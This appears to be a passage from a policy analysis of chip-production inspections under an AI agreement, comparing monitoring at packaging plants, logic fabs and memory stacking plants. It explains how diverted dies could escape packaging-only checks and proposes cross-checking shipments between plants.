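The argument for concentrating inspections on packaging plants is that their output can be counted. Each plant produces finished units that inspectors can tag, and it is where logic dies and memory from separate supply chains are joined. Most CoWoS capacity serves AI, so inspectors would spend little time on phone chips. There are few large plants, and resident inspectors are not unusual in other industries. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at each commercial nuclear power plant. Baker's plan for chip accounting would instead have inspectors watch for AI chips leaving fabs, where most are still parts of wafers, and it has no entry for packaging plants.

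Packaging inspections alone would miss anything that never reached the declared plant. Suppose a fab makes 33,000 good dies in a month and the packaging plant receives 32,000. The packaging plant's accounts can balance while the other 1,000 dies, enough for 500 accelerators, go to a hidden line. Inspectors would find the gap only by comparing the fab's shipments with the packaging plant's receipts. They would have to make the same comparison for memory stacks, and neither comparison would reveal dies or stacks that the state had stockpiled before the agreement.

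Koopmanschap and Barten expect covert fabs to become feasible if dangerous AI systems come to need less computing power. Covert packaging is already easier than covert fabrication, and it would become easier still. Inspectors would then depend more on counting dies at the fab, because a state can't package dies it doesn't have. Inspectors who watched only packaging plants would also miss chips that need neither HBM nor a CoWoS-class package.

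A workable arrangement would put the most detailed monitoring at packaging plants, with serial numbers, full scrap counts and random tests. At logic fabs, inspectors would check masks, wafer maps and shipments of accelerator dies, but would not monitor phone chip production. At stacking plants, they would count base dies and finished stacks. Each shipment between plants would then appear in both plants' records, so an operator would have to falsify both to hide it.
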